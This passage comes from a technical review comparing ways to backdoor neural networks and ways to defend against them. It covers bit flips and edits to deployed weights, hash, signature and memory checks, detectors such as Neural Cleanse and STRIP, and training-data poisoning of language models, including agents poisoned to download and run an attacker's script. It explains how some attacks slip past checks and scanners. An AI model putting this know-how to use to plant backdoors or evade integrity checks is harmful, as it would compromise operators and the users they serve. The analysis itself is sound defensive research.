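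A model's size matters most when it no longer fits on one card. At 16 bits per weight, a 30-billion-weight model takes up about 60 gigabytes, while an RTX A6000 has 48. If an operator divides each layer evenly among eight cards, an attacker who can corrupt one card's memory reaches only an eighth of the weights. Fifty chosen bits would almost certainly be spread over several cards, so the attacker would need suitable faults on each. Attacks that need only a few flips are less affected. *TFL* can confine its flips to the final layer, and an attacker could restrict the search to the part of that layer on one card, though this would probably require more flips or do more damage to other answers. The split doesn't affect an attacker who edits the file before the operator divides it.

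## Which safeguards stop it, and how long does the change last?

An owner can check a model's file before loading it, watch the model while it runs, or restore a clean copy afterwards. Each misses some kinds of change, so the choice depends on how the attacker is likely to get in.

### Checking the file before it loads

The simplest safeguard is to let only a few accounts write to the model's file. This stops ordinary programs from editing it, but not an administrator or someone who has stolen the password to one of those accounts.

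The owner can check whether a model file has changed by using a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a digest. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. If the model's digest matches the approved one, the file is the approved file. But the approved digest has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. If the publisher lists it on the download page, someone who takes over the publishing account can replace both the file and the digest.

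A digital signature avoids that problem. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. An attacker who has only the publisher's password can upload an altered model but can't sign it. Signing doesn't help if the attacker alters the model before the publisher signs it, because the signature will still be valid.

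Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the original model was clean. A developer can unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it. Mithril Security could also have signed PoisonGPT with its own key, and the signature would have been valid, so users need to know whose key to expect.

It is unclear how many operators verify signed models in 2026. A count of signed models wouldn't settle this, because a signature protects only users whose software verifies it and rejects files that fail.

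The file can also pass its check while the program receives different data, as in the load-time attack by Qi and colleagues. Hashing the data the program received would expose the substitution, unless the attacker also tampers with that check.

### How much does it cost to keep checking?

Detecting a change made after loading requires checking the weights in memory. The owner can hash them at intervals and compare the result with a digest from a trusted copy. That copy has to be in the same format as the running model, because many programs convert weights when loading them. If the owner instead takes the digest from the weights in memory at start-up, a model altered during loading becomes the approved version.

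A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 14 gigabytes. Assume that one processor core can hash 2 gigabytes a second, which is plausible for SHA-256 on a recent processor with built-in instructions for it. One full check then takes

$$t = \frac{7 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{2 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes per second}} = 7\ \text{seconds}$$

The table shows the overhead of repeating that check and how long a change would go unnoticed if it happened at a random moment. The last column assumes a service that answers 10 requests a second.

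| Time between checks | Share of one core used | Average time before the check | Answers given in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11.7% | 30 seconds | 300 |
| 10 minutes | 1.2% | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| 1 hour | 0.19% | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | 12 hours | 432,000 |

Hourly checks add almost no overhead, but an attacker may need only one triggered input, which can be sent between checks. Someone who knows the schedule can change the weights just after a check and use the backdoor for nearly an hour. An attacker who writes to memory through software could also restore the original weights before the next check. Restoring them is harder with memory faults, since a weak cell usually flips in only one direction.

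Hashing the weights before every answer would close most of the gap but add 7 seconds to each answer. Splitting the work across several cores could reduce that delay. If the weights are on a graphics card, either the card has to do the hashing or the program has to copy 14 gigabytes back to main memory each time.

### Cheaper checks

To save time, some schemes check fewer weights or compute something simpler than a cryptographic hash. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) describes several. HASHTAG checks only the layers that seem most vulnerable. RADAR stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. The checksum has only four possible values, so if all four were equally likely, an arbitrary change to a group would go undetected a quarter of the time.

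NeuroPots combines a check with a trap:

1. Before deployment, the owner creates "honey neurons", which look like especially good targets to an attacker searching for sensitive bits.
2. The owner computes a checksum for the weights an attacker is likely to choose, and keeps a clean copy of the weights in a protected part of the processor.
3. While the model runs, the program recomputes the checksum and compares it with the stored one.
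4. If they differ, the program restores the weights from the clean copy.

A plain sum shows the principle. If four stored weights are 75, −20, 14 and 31, their sum is 100. Flipping the second-highest bit of the first weight turns 75 into 11, and the sum drops to 36. (Two changes that cancelled out would fool a plain sum, which is one reason to prefer a proper hash where there is time for it.)

According to figures Yan and colleagues collected, NeuroPots countered 93.3 per cent of an attack meant to ruin a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10. It increased running time by 9.7 per cent and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Backdoor attacks might not target the honey neurons it uses as bait, however. OneFlip chooses weights by the pattern of bits in the exponent, and subnet replacement overwrites a path regardless of its weights, so neither method particularly favours honey neurons.

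### Protecting the weights or moving them

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program's code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Running the whole model inside one should stop an administrator from overwriting its weights in the usual way.

Memory faults don't depend on permissions, but many of these environments encrypt memory. With the usual encryption methods, flipping one stored bit turns a block of 16 bytes into random-looking data when the processor decrypts it. The attacker can still damage the four 32-bit weights in that block but can't give them the specific values a backdoor needs. An environment that also verifies its memory would detect the damage.

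Protected execution doesn't help if the model already has a backdoor when it enters the environment, so the owner still has to check the file. An option that uses fewer resources is to keep only the reference material inside the environment, as NeuroPots does with its clean copy.

*ObfusBFA* leaves the weights in ordinary memory but makes their positions unpredictable. Each time the model loads, the program inserts neurons whose weights are all zero, or layers that pass their input on unchanged. These additions move the original weights without changing the model's answers, so an attacker who worked out a target from the public file flips the wrong bit.

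Yan and colleagues tested this on a backdoor by running the published code for Targeted Bit Trojan against five models, with and without the extra neurons and layers. Success rates are given as percentages.

| Images and model | Bit flips | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 97 | 93.99 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 147 | 76.78 | 8.11 |
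| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 130 | 77.49 | 6.04 |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 126 | 98.69 | 4.89 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 131 | 100 | 0 |

On a ResNet-20, the defence increased running time by 6.6 per cent and did not reduce accuracy. It also worked against attacks that only destroy accuracy.

Yan and colleagues then tried an attacker who knows about the defence and flips every bit within 11 positions of each target. The backdoor still failed, but the defence had an easy test to pass because 11 bits in an 8-bit model reach only a weight or two on either side. One added neuron can move later weights by dozens or hundreds of positions.

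The defence also depends on secrecy. An attacker who can read the running model, as the GPUBreach team did on a graphics card, can find the weights again. Yan and colleagues propose creating a new layout about every 10 minutes because flipping bits with Rowhammer takes hours. But they also say in the same paper that it may take dozens of seconds, which would give an attacker enough time to act before the layout changes. If someone has already altered the model's file, the program will preserve the backdoor with the rest of the model.

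### Watching the model's behaviour

Another approach is to look for signs of tampering in the outputs of the model's layers. The hardware monitor in *BARE-AI* records statistics about each layer's outputs, such as how many are near zero and how widely they are spread. A small classifier compares these statistics with a profile of the clean model and classifies the deployed model as clean or altered.

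The tests of this detection method included only random bit flips and attacks meant to reduce the model's accuracy, and none used a trigger. Detection accuracy was 95 to 98 per cent for flips in exponent bits and 90 to 93 per cent for sign bits, but only 70 to 75 per cent for mantissa bits, where flips change a weight least.

A backdoor should be harder to notice, because the attacker designs it to preserve ordinary behaviour. OneFlip changes one weight in the final layer, so the earlier layers' outputs on an ordinary image are unchanged. The monitor might have a better chance of detecting the backdoor when the trigger appears, because the trigger makes one neuron respond unusually strongly, but this needs testing.

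The false-alarm rate in the tests with one to eight random flips was between 2.9 and 4.2 per cent. Because the design evaluates each input separately, a service with a million inputs a day would get about 29,000 to 42,000 false alarms a day at those rates.

*BARE-AI* reports that the monitor adds less than 3 per cent to energy use, less than 4 per cent to chip area and about 10 per cent to running time. Using only 20 of the available measurements reduces the extra time to 6.3 per cent. The team measured these increases for a small neural network designed to fit on the chip, but measured accuracy for a much larger detector that combines three classifiers and runs in software on a graphics card. The paper doesn't report the small network's accuracy.

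When the monitor flags a layer, it can replace weights far from the layer's usual range with the layer's average. If it flags the final layer after a OneFlip attack, this repair could undo the attack, because the altered weight is unusually large for that layer. The repair works less well for language models. After 100 flips cut Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 67.3 to 22 per cent, the repair raised it only to 27 per cent.

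The owner can also run the calculation twice and compare the answers, which doubles the computation. Each run needs its own copy of the weights, because two runs that read the same altered weight will produce the same wrong answer. DeepDyve, one of the schemes Yan and colleagues review, instead uses a separate checker network, which adds 9.1 per cent to the computation on CIFAR-10. In principle, a separate network should work well against backdoors, because a trigger computed for one network may have no effect on another.

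### Correct weights, altered program

Like GPUBreach's attack on cuBLAS, FrameFlip changes the program rather than the weights, so weight checks don't detect it. It flips one bit in OpenBLAS, a software library that many programs use for matrix arithmetic. Compiled programs contain conditional jumps, instructions that determine which step runs next based on a comparison. Changing one bit can reverse the condition, so the program jumps when it should continue to the next instruction.

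Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a compiled copy of the library, one at a time. Only 85 of the changes reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, cutting it from 91.67 to 31.2 per cent on average. Another 148 caused crashes or timeouts.

FrameFlip only sabotages the model, without adding a backdoor, but it shows that correct weights don't guarantee correct answers. The owner also has to check the program and its libraries, which is quick compared with checking the weights. The library in these tests is about 13 megabytes, so hashing it at the speed assumed earlier would take less than a hundredth of a second.

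*ObfusBFA* can also shift the library's code by inserting instructions that do nothing. This restored full accuracy in every FrameFlip test. Running times ranged from 13 per cent faster to 5 per cent slower, so any real slowdown is probably small.

### Do backdoor detectors find it?

Model owners can repeat a backdoor scan after release, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call OneFlip "practically immune" to backdoor detectors. Their reason is that a scan before release can't find a later change. They acknowledge that owners can scan again, but object that scans are periodic and resource-intensive. They didn't run any of the detectors on an altered model, but Qi and colleagues did, with mixed results.

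**Neural Cleanse** searches for a trigger by computing, for each class, the smallest pattern that pushes images into that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Qi and colleagues tested it on two VGG-16 models with the same phoenix trigger, one backdoored by data poisoning and the other by subnet replacement. In the poisoned model, Neural Cleanse recovered small patches that matched the trigger's position, with a total size below 5. In the subnet-replacement model, the patterns had a size above 40, looked something like a bird (the target class), and resembled those from the clean model.

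Neural Cleanse follows the gradient of the target score with respect to the pixels. In the altered model, that gradient is roughly

$$\nabla_x s_{\hat{y}}(x) \approx \nabla_x \tilde{F}(x) + \nabla_x s'_{\hat{y}}(x)$$

where $\tilde{F}$ is the inserted detector and $s'_{\hat{y}}$ is the target score from the rest of the network. Qi and colleagues suggest that the first term is much smaller than the second on ordinary images, so the search follows the honest part of the network and misses the detector.

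The result may not apply to OneFlip, which finds its trigger with a search very similar to the one Neural Cleanse uses. A scan after the flip might therefore find that trigger or a similar one.

**Fine-Pruning** is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. It deletes neurons that activate little on ordinary images, then trains the model further on clean data. Qi and colleagues used a pruning ratio of 95 per cent and 20 rounds of training.

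| How the backdoor got in | Accuracy before | Attack success before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 93.11 | 100.00 | 73.70 | 0.00 |
| Subnet replacement | 92.40 | 97.75 | 70.46 | 99.03 |

The inserted detector survived pruning because only its final output has to stay quiet on ordinary images, while its neurons in the pruned layer may be active. Both models lost about 20 points of accuracy, so few owners would accept pruning even when it works.

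**STRIP** checks each input as it arrives. It makes 100 copies, blends each one with a different ordinary image, and looks at the model's answers. A strong trigger tends to force the same answer every time, while the answers for a clean image vary. STRIP measures the variation as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. A low average suggests a trigger. With the threshold set to flag 10 per cent of clean images by mistake, STRIP caught 89.25 per cent of triggered images in the subnet-replacement model, compared with 81.70 per cent in the poisoned one.

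Those are good detection rates, but the false alarms are a problem if triggers are rare. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, STRIP would flag about 1,000 clean images for each triggered one. It also runs the model 100 extra times for every input. Qi and colleagues add that it did much worse on blended, printed and photo-filter triggers, but they don't give the figures.

### What removes the change?

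**Reloading** the model from a clean file removes a change that exists only in memory, provided the machine reads the file from disk. Operating systems often keep recently read files in spare memory. If the altered bit is in that stored copy, restarting the program may load the same altered weights again. The owner can force a new read from disk, for example by rebooting the machine.

**Replacing the model** with a new version removes the old weights from both places, as long as the developer didn't build the new version from the altered one.

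**Moving the service to another machine** removes an altered weight, as a reload does, if the new machine reads a clean file. It also forces an attacker who uses memory faults to start again. But some cloud systems can move a running virtual machine by copying its memory, which would copy the altered weight too.

**Converting the model** to a lower precision helps if the owner starts from the clean file. If they start from the altered weights, the backdoor may well survive. Suppose OneFlip has raised a weight to 1.5 in a layer where every other weight lies between −1 and 1. A conversion that scales the largest weight to 127 would store the altered weight as 127, with a scale factor of about 0.0118, which preserves its value almost exactly. The other weights would lose a little precision.

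**Fine-tuning** is the least predictable remedy. Training on ordinary images should do little to change a trigger detector that doesn't activate on them, and the Fine-Pruning result is consistent with that. BadEdit's backdoors in language models also mostly survived further training.

Fine-tuning can, however, spoil an attack that hasn't happened yet. If the owner retrains a public model and keeps the result private, the attacker's list of bits is out of date. Li and colleagues retrained their models for five rounds and adapted OneFlip for an attacker who doesn't know the new weights. This attacker tries the original bit, then the six other usable bits in the same exponent. The table gives attack success in per cent, alongside the earlier figures for the trigger alone.

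| Images and model | Average over all attempts | Best attempt | Trigger alone, before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.29 | 99.88 | 14.26 |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 5.23 | 99.06 | 4.57 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 1.40 | 99.93 | 1.36 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 2.15 | 98.89 | 0.65 |

The average attempt works about as well as the trigger would without any flip. Li and colleagues emphasize the best attempts and conclude that the threat remains. But they found those attempts by testing every combination on the retrained model, which an attacker can't do without the model's weights.

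A real attacker would have to flip a bit, send triggered inputs to the live service, and try again if nothing happened. That could take up to seven flips per weight, and each flip needs a suitable memory cell. Every failed attempt would also alter the weight in some other way. Retraining therefore makes the attack much harder but not impossible. The averages barely changed between the first and fifth rounds, so a short retraining may be enough. Retraining also lowered the ImageNet model's accuracy from 81.07 to 79.63 per cent.

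### Which safeguard covers which route?

The table matches the main safeguards to the five ways of getting access. Several entries are inferences from how the safeguard works, because few of these combinations have been tested with a backdoor.

| Safeguard | Altered before download | Altered stored file | Altered during loading | Overwritten in a running process | Memory faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
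| File permissions | No | Stop ordinary accounts | No | No | Block some attacks, if others can't read the file |
| Hash or signature checked before loading | Detects changes made after the publisher approved the file | Detects | No | No | No |
| Repeated hash of the weights in memory | Only with a clean reference | Only with a clean reference | Detects, with a clean reference | Detects at the next check, unless the attacker tampers with it | Detects at the next check |
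| Protected execution | No | Only if it checks the file | Yes, if it also protects the loading program | Prevents most changes | Prevents chosen values, if memory is encrypted |
| Shifting weights in memory (*ObfusBFA*) | No | No | No | Only if the attacker can't read memory | Worked in software tests |
| Activation monitoring (*BARE-AI*) | No, if the profile comes from the altered model | Untested on backdoors | Untested on backdoors | Untested on backdoors | Untested on backdoors |
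| Repeated backdoor scan | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect | May detect |
| Reloading a trusted file | Only if the trusted file predates the change | Yes | Only after removing the interception | Yes, until the attacker repeats it | Yes, until the attacker repeats it |

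## How does it compare with poisoning the training data?

Signatures don't show that a model was clean when its publisher signed it, and data poisoning exploits that gap. The attacker plants bad examples where a developer will collect them, and the developer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. The attacker may never need to enter the victim's systems.

### How bad examples teach a backdoor

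Suppose an attacker gets some pictures into the training set of the traffic-sign classifier. They show many different signs, each with a yellow square stuck on it, and every label says "speed limit". Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over the whole set:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f(x,w),\,y\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f(\mathcal{T}(x),w),\,\hat{y}\big)\Big]$$

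Here $N$ is the number of pictures, $L$ is the loss on one picture, and the other symbols are as before. Unlike the deployment-stage attacker, a poisoner has no limit on how many weights change, and the victim pays for the computing. The poisoned pictures have little in common except the square, so training reduces the loss on them most easily by linking the square to "speed limit".

A small share of poisoned pictures can be enough to create a backdoor, because pictures that the classifier already gets right have little effect on training. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are poisoned, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every clean picture and the attacker's label a probability of 0.01 on every poisoned one. The clean pictures then add about 99 to the total loss and the poisoned ones about 460, so 1 per cent of the pictures produce 82 per cent of the loss.

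Gu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of backdoor in 2017, but they trained the model themselves, so their experiment didn't show how an attacker would get bad examples into someone else's data. Later researchers made the examples harder to spot. Abbasi and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

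In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argued that outsiders could tamper with training data. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose what later downloaders receive from it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, cite the paper's estimate that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

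Carlini and colleagues also considered malicious edits to Wikipedia. According to a later summary, an attacker might alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text and thereby 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a training set for language models. The second figure is right only if Wikipedia makes up about 4 per cent of Dolma. In the newer Dolma 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 per cent of documents, so an attacker could probably alter much less than 0.27 per cent of the data this way.

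### The 250-document result

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker could poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the share is the right measure.

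The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training, and trained additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination.

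A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then had the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i)\Big)$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the probability of the $i$th of $n$ tokens, given the tokens before it. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

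The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same average length (1,680 tokens) would make up 0.1 per cent of the data.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
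| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which should have diluted the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, and that this offsets the dilution.

The same pattern held for two other behaviours. One backdoor made a partly trained 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to this second backdoor's success.

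The study has considerable limits. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so the study doesn't test whether an outsider could. A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. At least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic's own summary describes these as simple backdoors for "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that teaching a model to produce gibberish doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a much larger one to steal data.

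Other fine-tuning experiments support the basic finding. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 or 10,000 examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small add-on files that modify a model, reports that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

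### Harder behaviour takes more poison

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker if it makes the model take actions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. Only the pretraining data was poisoned. The models then went through fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks, all with clean data.

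The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in ordinary work on that company's machines. The other was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. Fake conversations demonstrating the behaviour were far less effective.

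The poison consisted of about 500,000 short documents, which made up 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion training tokens. The table shows how often, in per cent, the finished agents issued the malicious command.

| Model size (weights) | File path, single try | File path, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
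| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

The attack succeeded 50.9 per cent of the time with a single try, which is the fair rate to compare with the image-classifier attacks. The abstract's figure of roughly 92 per cent is the success rate with 32 tries. Models without the poison never issued the command.

With only 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs. This doesn't quite count as a failure to replicate Souly and colleagues' result, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. Hu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents is a closer match, with slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used. In that run, with the rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4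 per cent of prompts.

Their smaller runs also raise doubts about whether only the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 per cent in 32 tries, while a 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens reached 0.8 per cent. But these were single runs, and at the full dose the larger model's results ranged from 3.8 to 20 per cent depending on the random seed.

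### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor changed little during the clean training stages. In the largest model, the 32-try success rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent at the end.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result. They used poisoned text to make models favour one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the poison raised the preference for the chosen brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size.

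The two teams' results don't necessarily conflict, because one team planted a general preference and the other a fixed response to a trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can erase an agent's backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer will later train the model can't be sure which of these will happen.

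### Does planted text reach the training set?

Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both added their documents directly to the training data. On the real web, a crawler has to collect the text, and then it has to survive filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled, text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those were on pages that passed the filters:

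$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So about one random page in 750 would carry the attacker's text into the training set. An attacker who posts only on pages with comments would succeed on about 4 per cent of them. The table applies both rates to the document counts from the experiments.

| Documents needed | What they achieved | Random pages to try | Pages with comments to post on |
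|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish, before later training | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 2,500 | Agent backdoor, rare string, 1.4% in 32 tries | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| 500,000 | Agent backdoor, file path, 92.7% in 32 tries | 370 million | 13 million |

Automated posting could manage the top row. The bottom row would be a huge spam campaign, and somebody would probably notice it.

All of these numbers favour the attacker, because they are based on every comment section accepting the post and no moderator deleting it. Each comment also counts as a whole document, although the test comments averaged 37.5 words. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. They found that text in automated advertisements wouldn't get into the training data, because the plain text that crawlers extract doesn't include it.

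Developers generally filter out most of the web text they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Basic filters cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion. An attacker who posted the same text everywhere would lose most of the copies. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting destroyed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

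Evidence from outside the laboratory shows that hostile text can get into training data. Opponents of AI companies run tools that feed bad text to web crawlers. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three sites running such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and one page in FineWeb, a finished training set. They also tested code from a service called Poison Fountain. Two-thirds of the samples they checked by hand had errors, yet 93.6 per cent passed a standard filter, compared with 95 per cent of ordinary code. These findings don't show a working backdoor, because none of the text was designed to teach a trigger and the researchers didn't measure its effect on any model.

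### The two attacks side by side

The table lists rewriting a deployed model's file separately from causing memory faults, because the two methods differ from each other almost as much as they differ from data poisoning.

| | Poisoning public data | Rewriting the model's file | Causing memory faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Somewhere to publish text or images | Write access or a publishing account | A program on the victim's machine, with vulnerable memory |
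| Knowledge of the model | Almost none | Architecture, and usually the weights | Architecture, and the weights in the part that changes |
| Cost | Low per document, but the number is uncertain | Low once the attacker has access | Hours or days of preparation per machine |
| Control over the result | Poor | Good | Moderate |
| Victims | Everyone who uses a model trained on the data | One machine, or everyone who downloads the file | Users of one running copy |
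| Persistence | In every copy, unless later training removes it | Until someone installs a clean file | Until a clean reload |
| Chance of detection | Low | High if the owner checks hashes, otherwise low | High with regular memory checks, otherwise low |
| Evidence outside the laboratory | Hostile text in public datasets, but no backdoor | Altered copies of real apps, on researchers' equipment | Bit flips on volunteers' computers, but no backdoor |

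Poisoning's clearest advantage is that the attacker needs less access and knowledge. Hu and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of its training data or the format of its conversations. Even subnet replacement, the least demanding of the weight attacks in this respect, requires knowing the exact architecture.

Cost is harder to judge. An attacker with write access can edit a small language model for a couple of dollars, but getting that access could take anything from guessing a password to a long intrusion. A poisoner pays for each document without knowing how many are enough. A trial training run would help them estimate the number, but Hu and colleagues' largest pretraining run took 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, and a frontier model would need vastly more computing.

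The poisoner also has the least control. Someone who edits weights can test the altered model first and discard it if it doesn't work, but a poisoner has to wait for the developer to finish training and can't fix a mistake afterwards. The single-try success rate of Hu and colleagues' best backdoor varied from 37 to 62 per cent between training runs with identical poison. An attacker who uses memory faults has more control than a poisoner but less than someone who edits weights directly, because they can test the planned bit flips on a copy but collateral flips may spoil the result.

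Poisoning can reach more people and last longer than changing a deployed model's weights, because the backdoor is in the original model. Every copy has it, so there is no clean file to reload. If the poisoned examples stay in the dataset, the next version may learn the backdoor too.

Hash checks don't help to detect a poisoned model. Ordinary tests didn't help either in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where poisoned models scored 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks and clean models scored 58.3 per cent. But the poisoned text may remain in web archives, where investigators could find it years later, whereas a change to the weights in memory can vanish with a restart.

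### Which assumptions decide the ranking?

Training data from the public web is hard to guard, so for models trained on it, we can't claim that weight attacks are more practical because training is guarded. Developers can't read 9.7 billion documents, and automatic filters mainly remove poor-quality text, so a well-written false statement about a file path can get through.

The evidence for poisoning is also incomplete, because nobody appears to have carried out a whole attack, from a public web page to a finished assistant that responds to a trigger. The success rates come from experiments that skipped data collection and filtering, and the study that estimated the odds of poisoned data getting through those steps didn't plant a triggered backdoor.

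The better method therefore mostly depends on three things. The most important is whether the attacker can already write to the model, because editing it is then quicker and more reliable than poisoning. If the attacker can't, the second is whether the victim trains on material that strangers can supply. The third is how complicated the behaviour is, because a few hundred poisoned documents were enough for gibberish but not for a malicious command.

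Poisoning the training data can't change a model that has finished training, so an attacker who wants to affect a model already in use has to change its weights or wait for the next version.

### A language model trained on the web

For an outsider attacking a large hosted model, poisoning the training data is more practical than changing the weights, because the provider collects text from strangers but doesn't give them access to its weights or machines.

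Poisoning still isn't easy. If success turns out to depend on the share of poisoned text, the attacker needs more poisoned documents as the dataset grows, and 0.1 per cent of *Olmo 3*'s deduplicated web collection would be 9.7 million documents. The attacker would also have to get them online before the crawl and keep them there. An employee with write access to the model would have little reason to go to this trouble.

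### A company classifier trained on private data

Poisoning the training data usually has the advantage of not requiring inside access. That advantage disappears if, for example, a factory trains a classifier on pictures that its own cameras take and its own staff label, because a stranger can't contribute to that dataset. The better target is then whichever folder is less protected, the one with the pictures or the one with the model.

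An edit to the model's weights takes effect as soon as the company loads the edited model, and the attacker can test it first. But if the company retrains from scratch every month, the edit is gone within a month, while poisoned pictures stay in the training data and each new model can learn the backdoor from them. An attacker who has only brief access and wants a lasting effect might therefore prefer to poison the pictures.

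An outsider might get a backdoor into the model if the company trains on customers' uploads or builds on a public encoder that already has a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a version of the encoder attack in which the backdoor stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder. Using private training data does not protect against this attack.

### An open model on a user's device

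If the user hasn't installed the model yet, the attacker's best plan is probably to publish an altered copy or add-on. The attacker has the full weights and can either edit them directly or fine-tune the model on poisoned examples on their own computers. The choice hardly matters to the victim, who receives a backdoored file either way. Comparing an altered copy with the original developer's signed version would reveal the change, but an add-on from a stranger may have no trusted original to compare it with.

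Once a clean copy of the model is on someone's laptop or phone, an attacker can no longer add a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker has to change the weights instead, but getting access to the device may be difficult.

### Attacks that combine training and deployment

An attacker can also prepare a model during training and make it misbehave later with a single bit flip, as in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*. The prepared model could pass a scan before release, but the attacker needs both influence over training and access to the victim's hardware. Anyone who can influence training could usually plant an ordinary backdoor without hardware access, so the combined attack makes sense mainly against a victim who scans carefully before release and rarely afterwards.

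The opposite combination uses memory faults during training. In 2022, Cai, Zhang and Yao, in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, considered a victim who trains on clean data in the cloud while the attacker runs a program on the same machine. The method has three steps:

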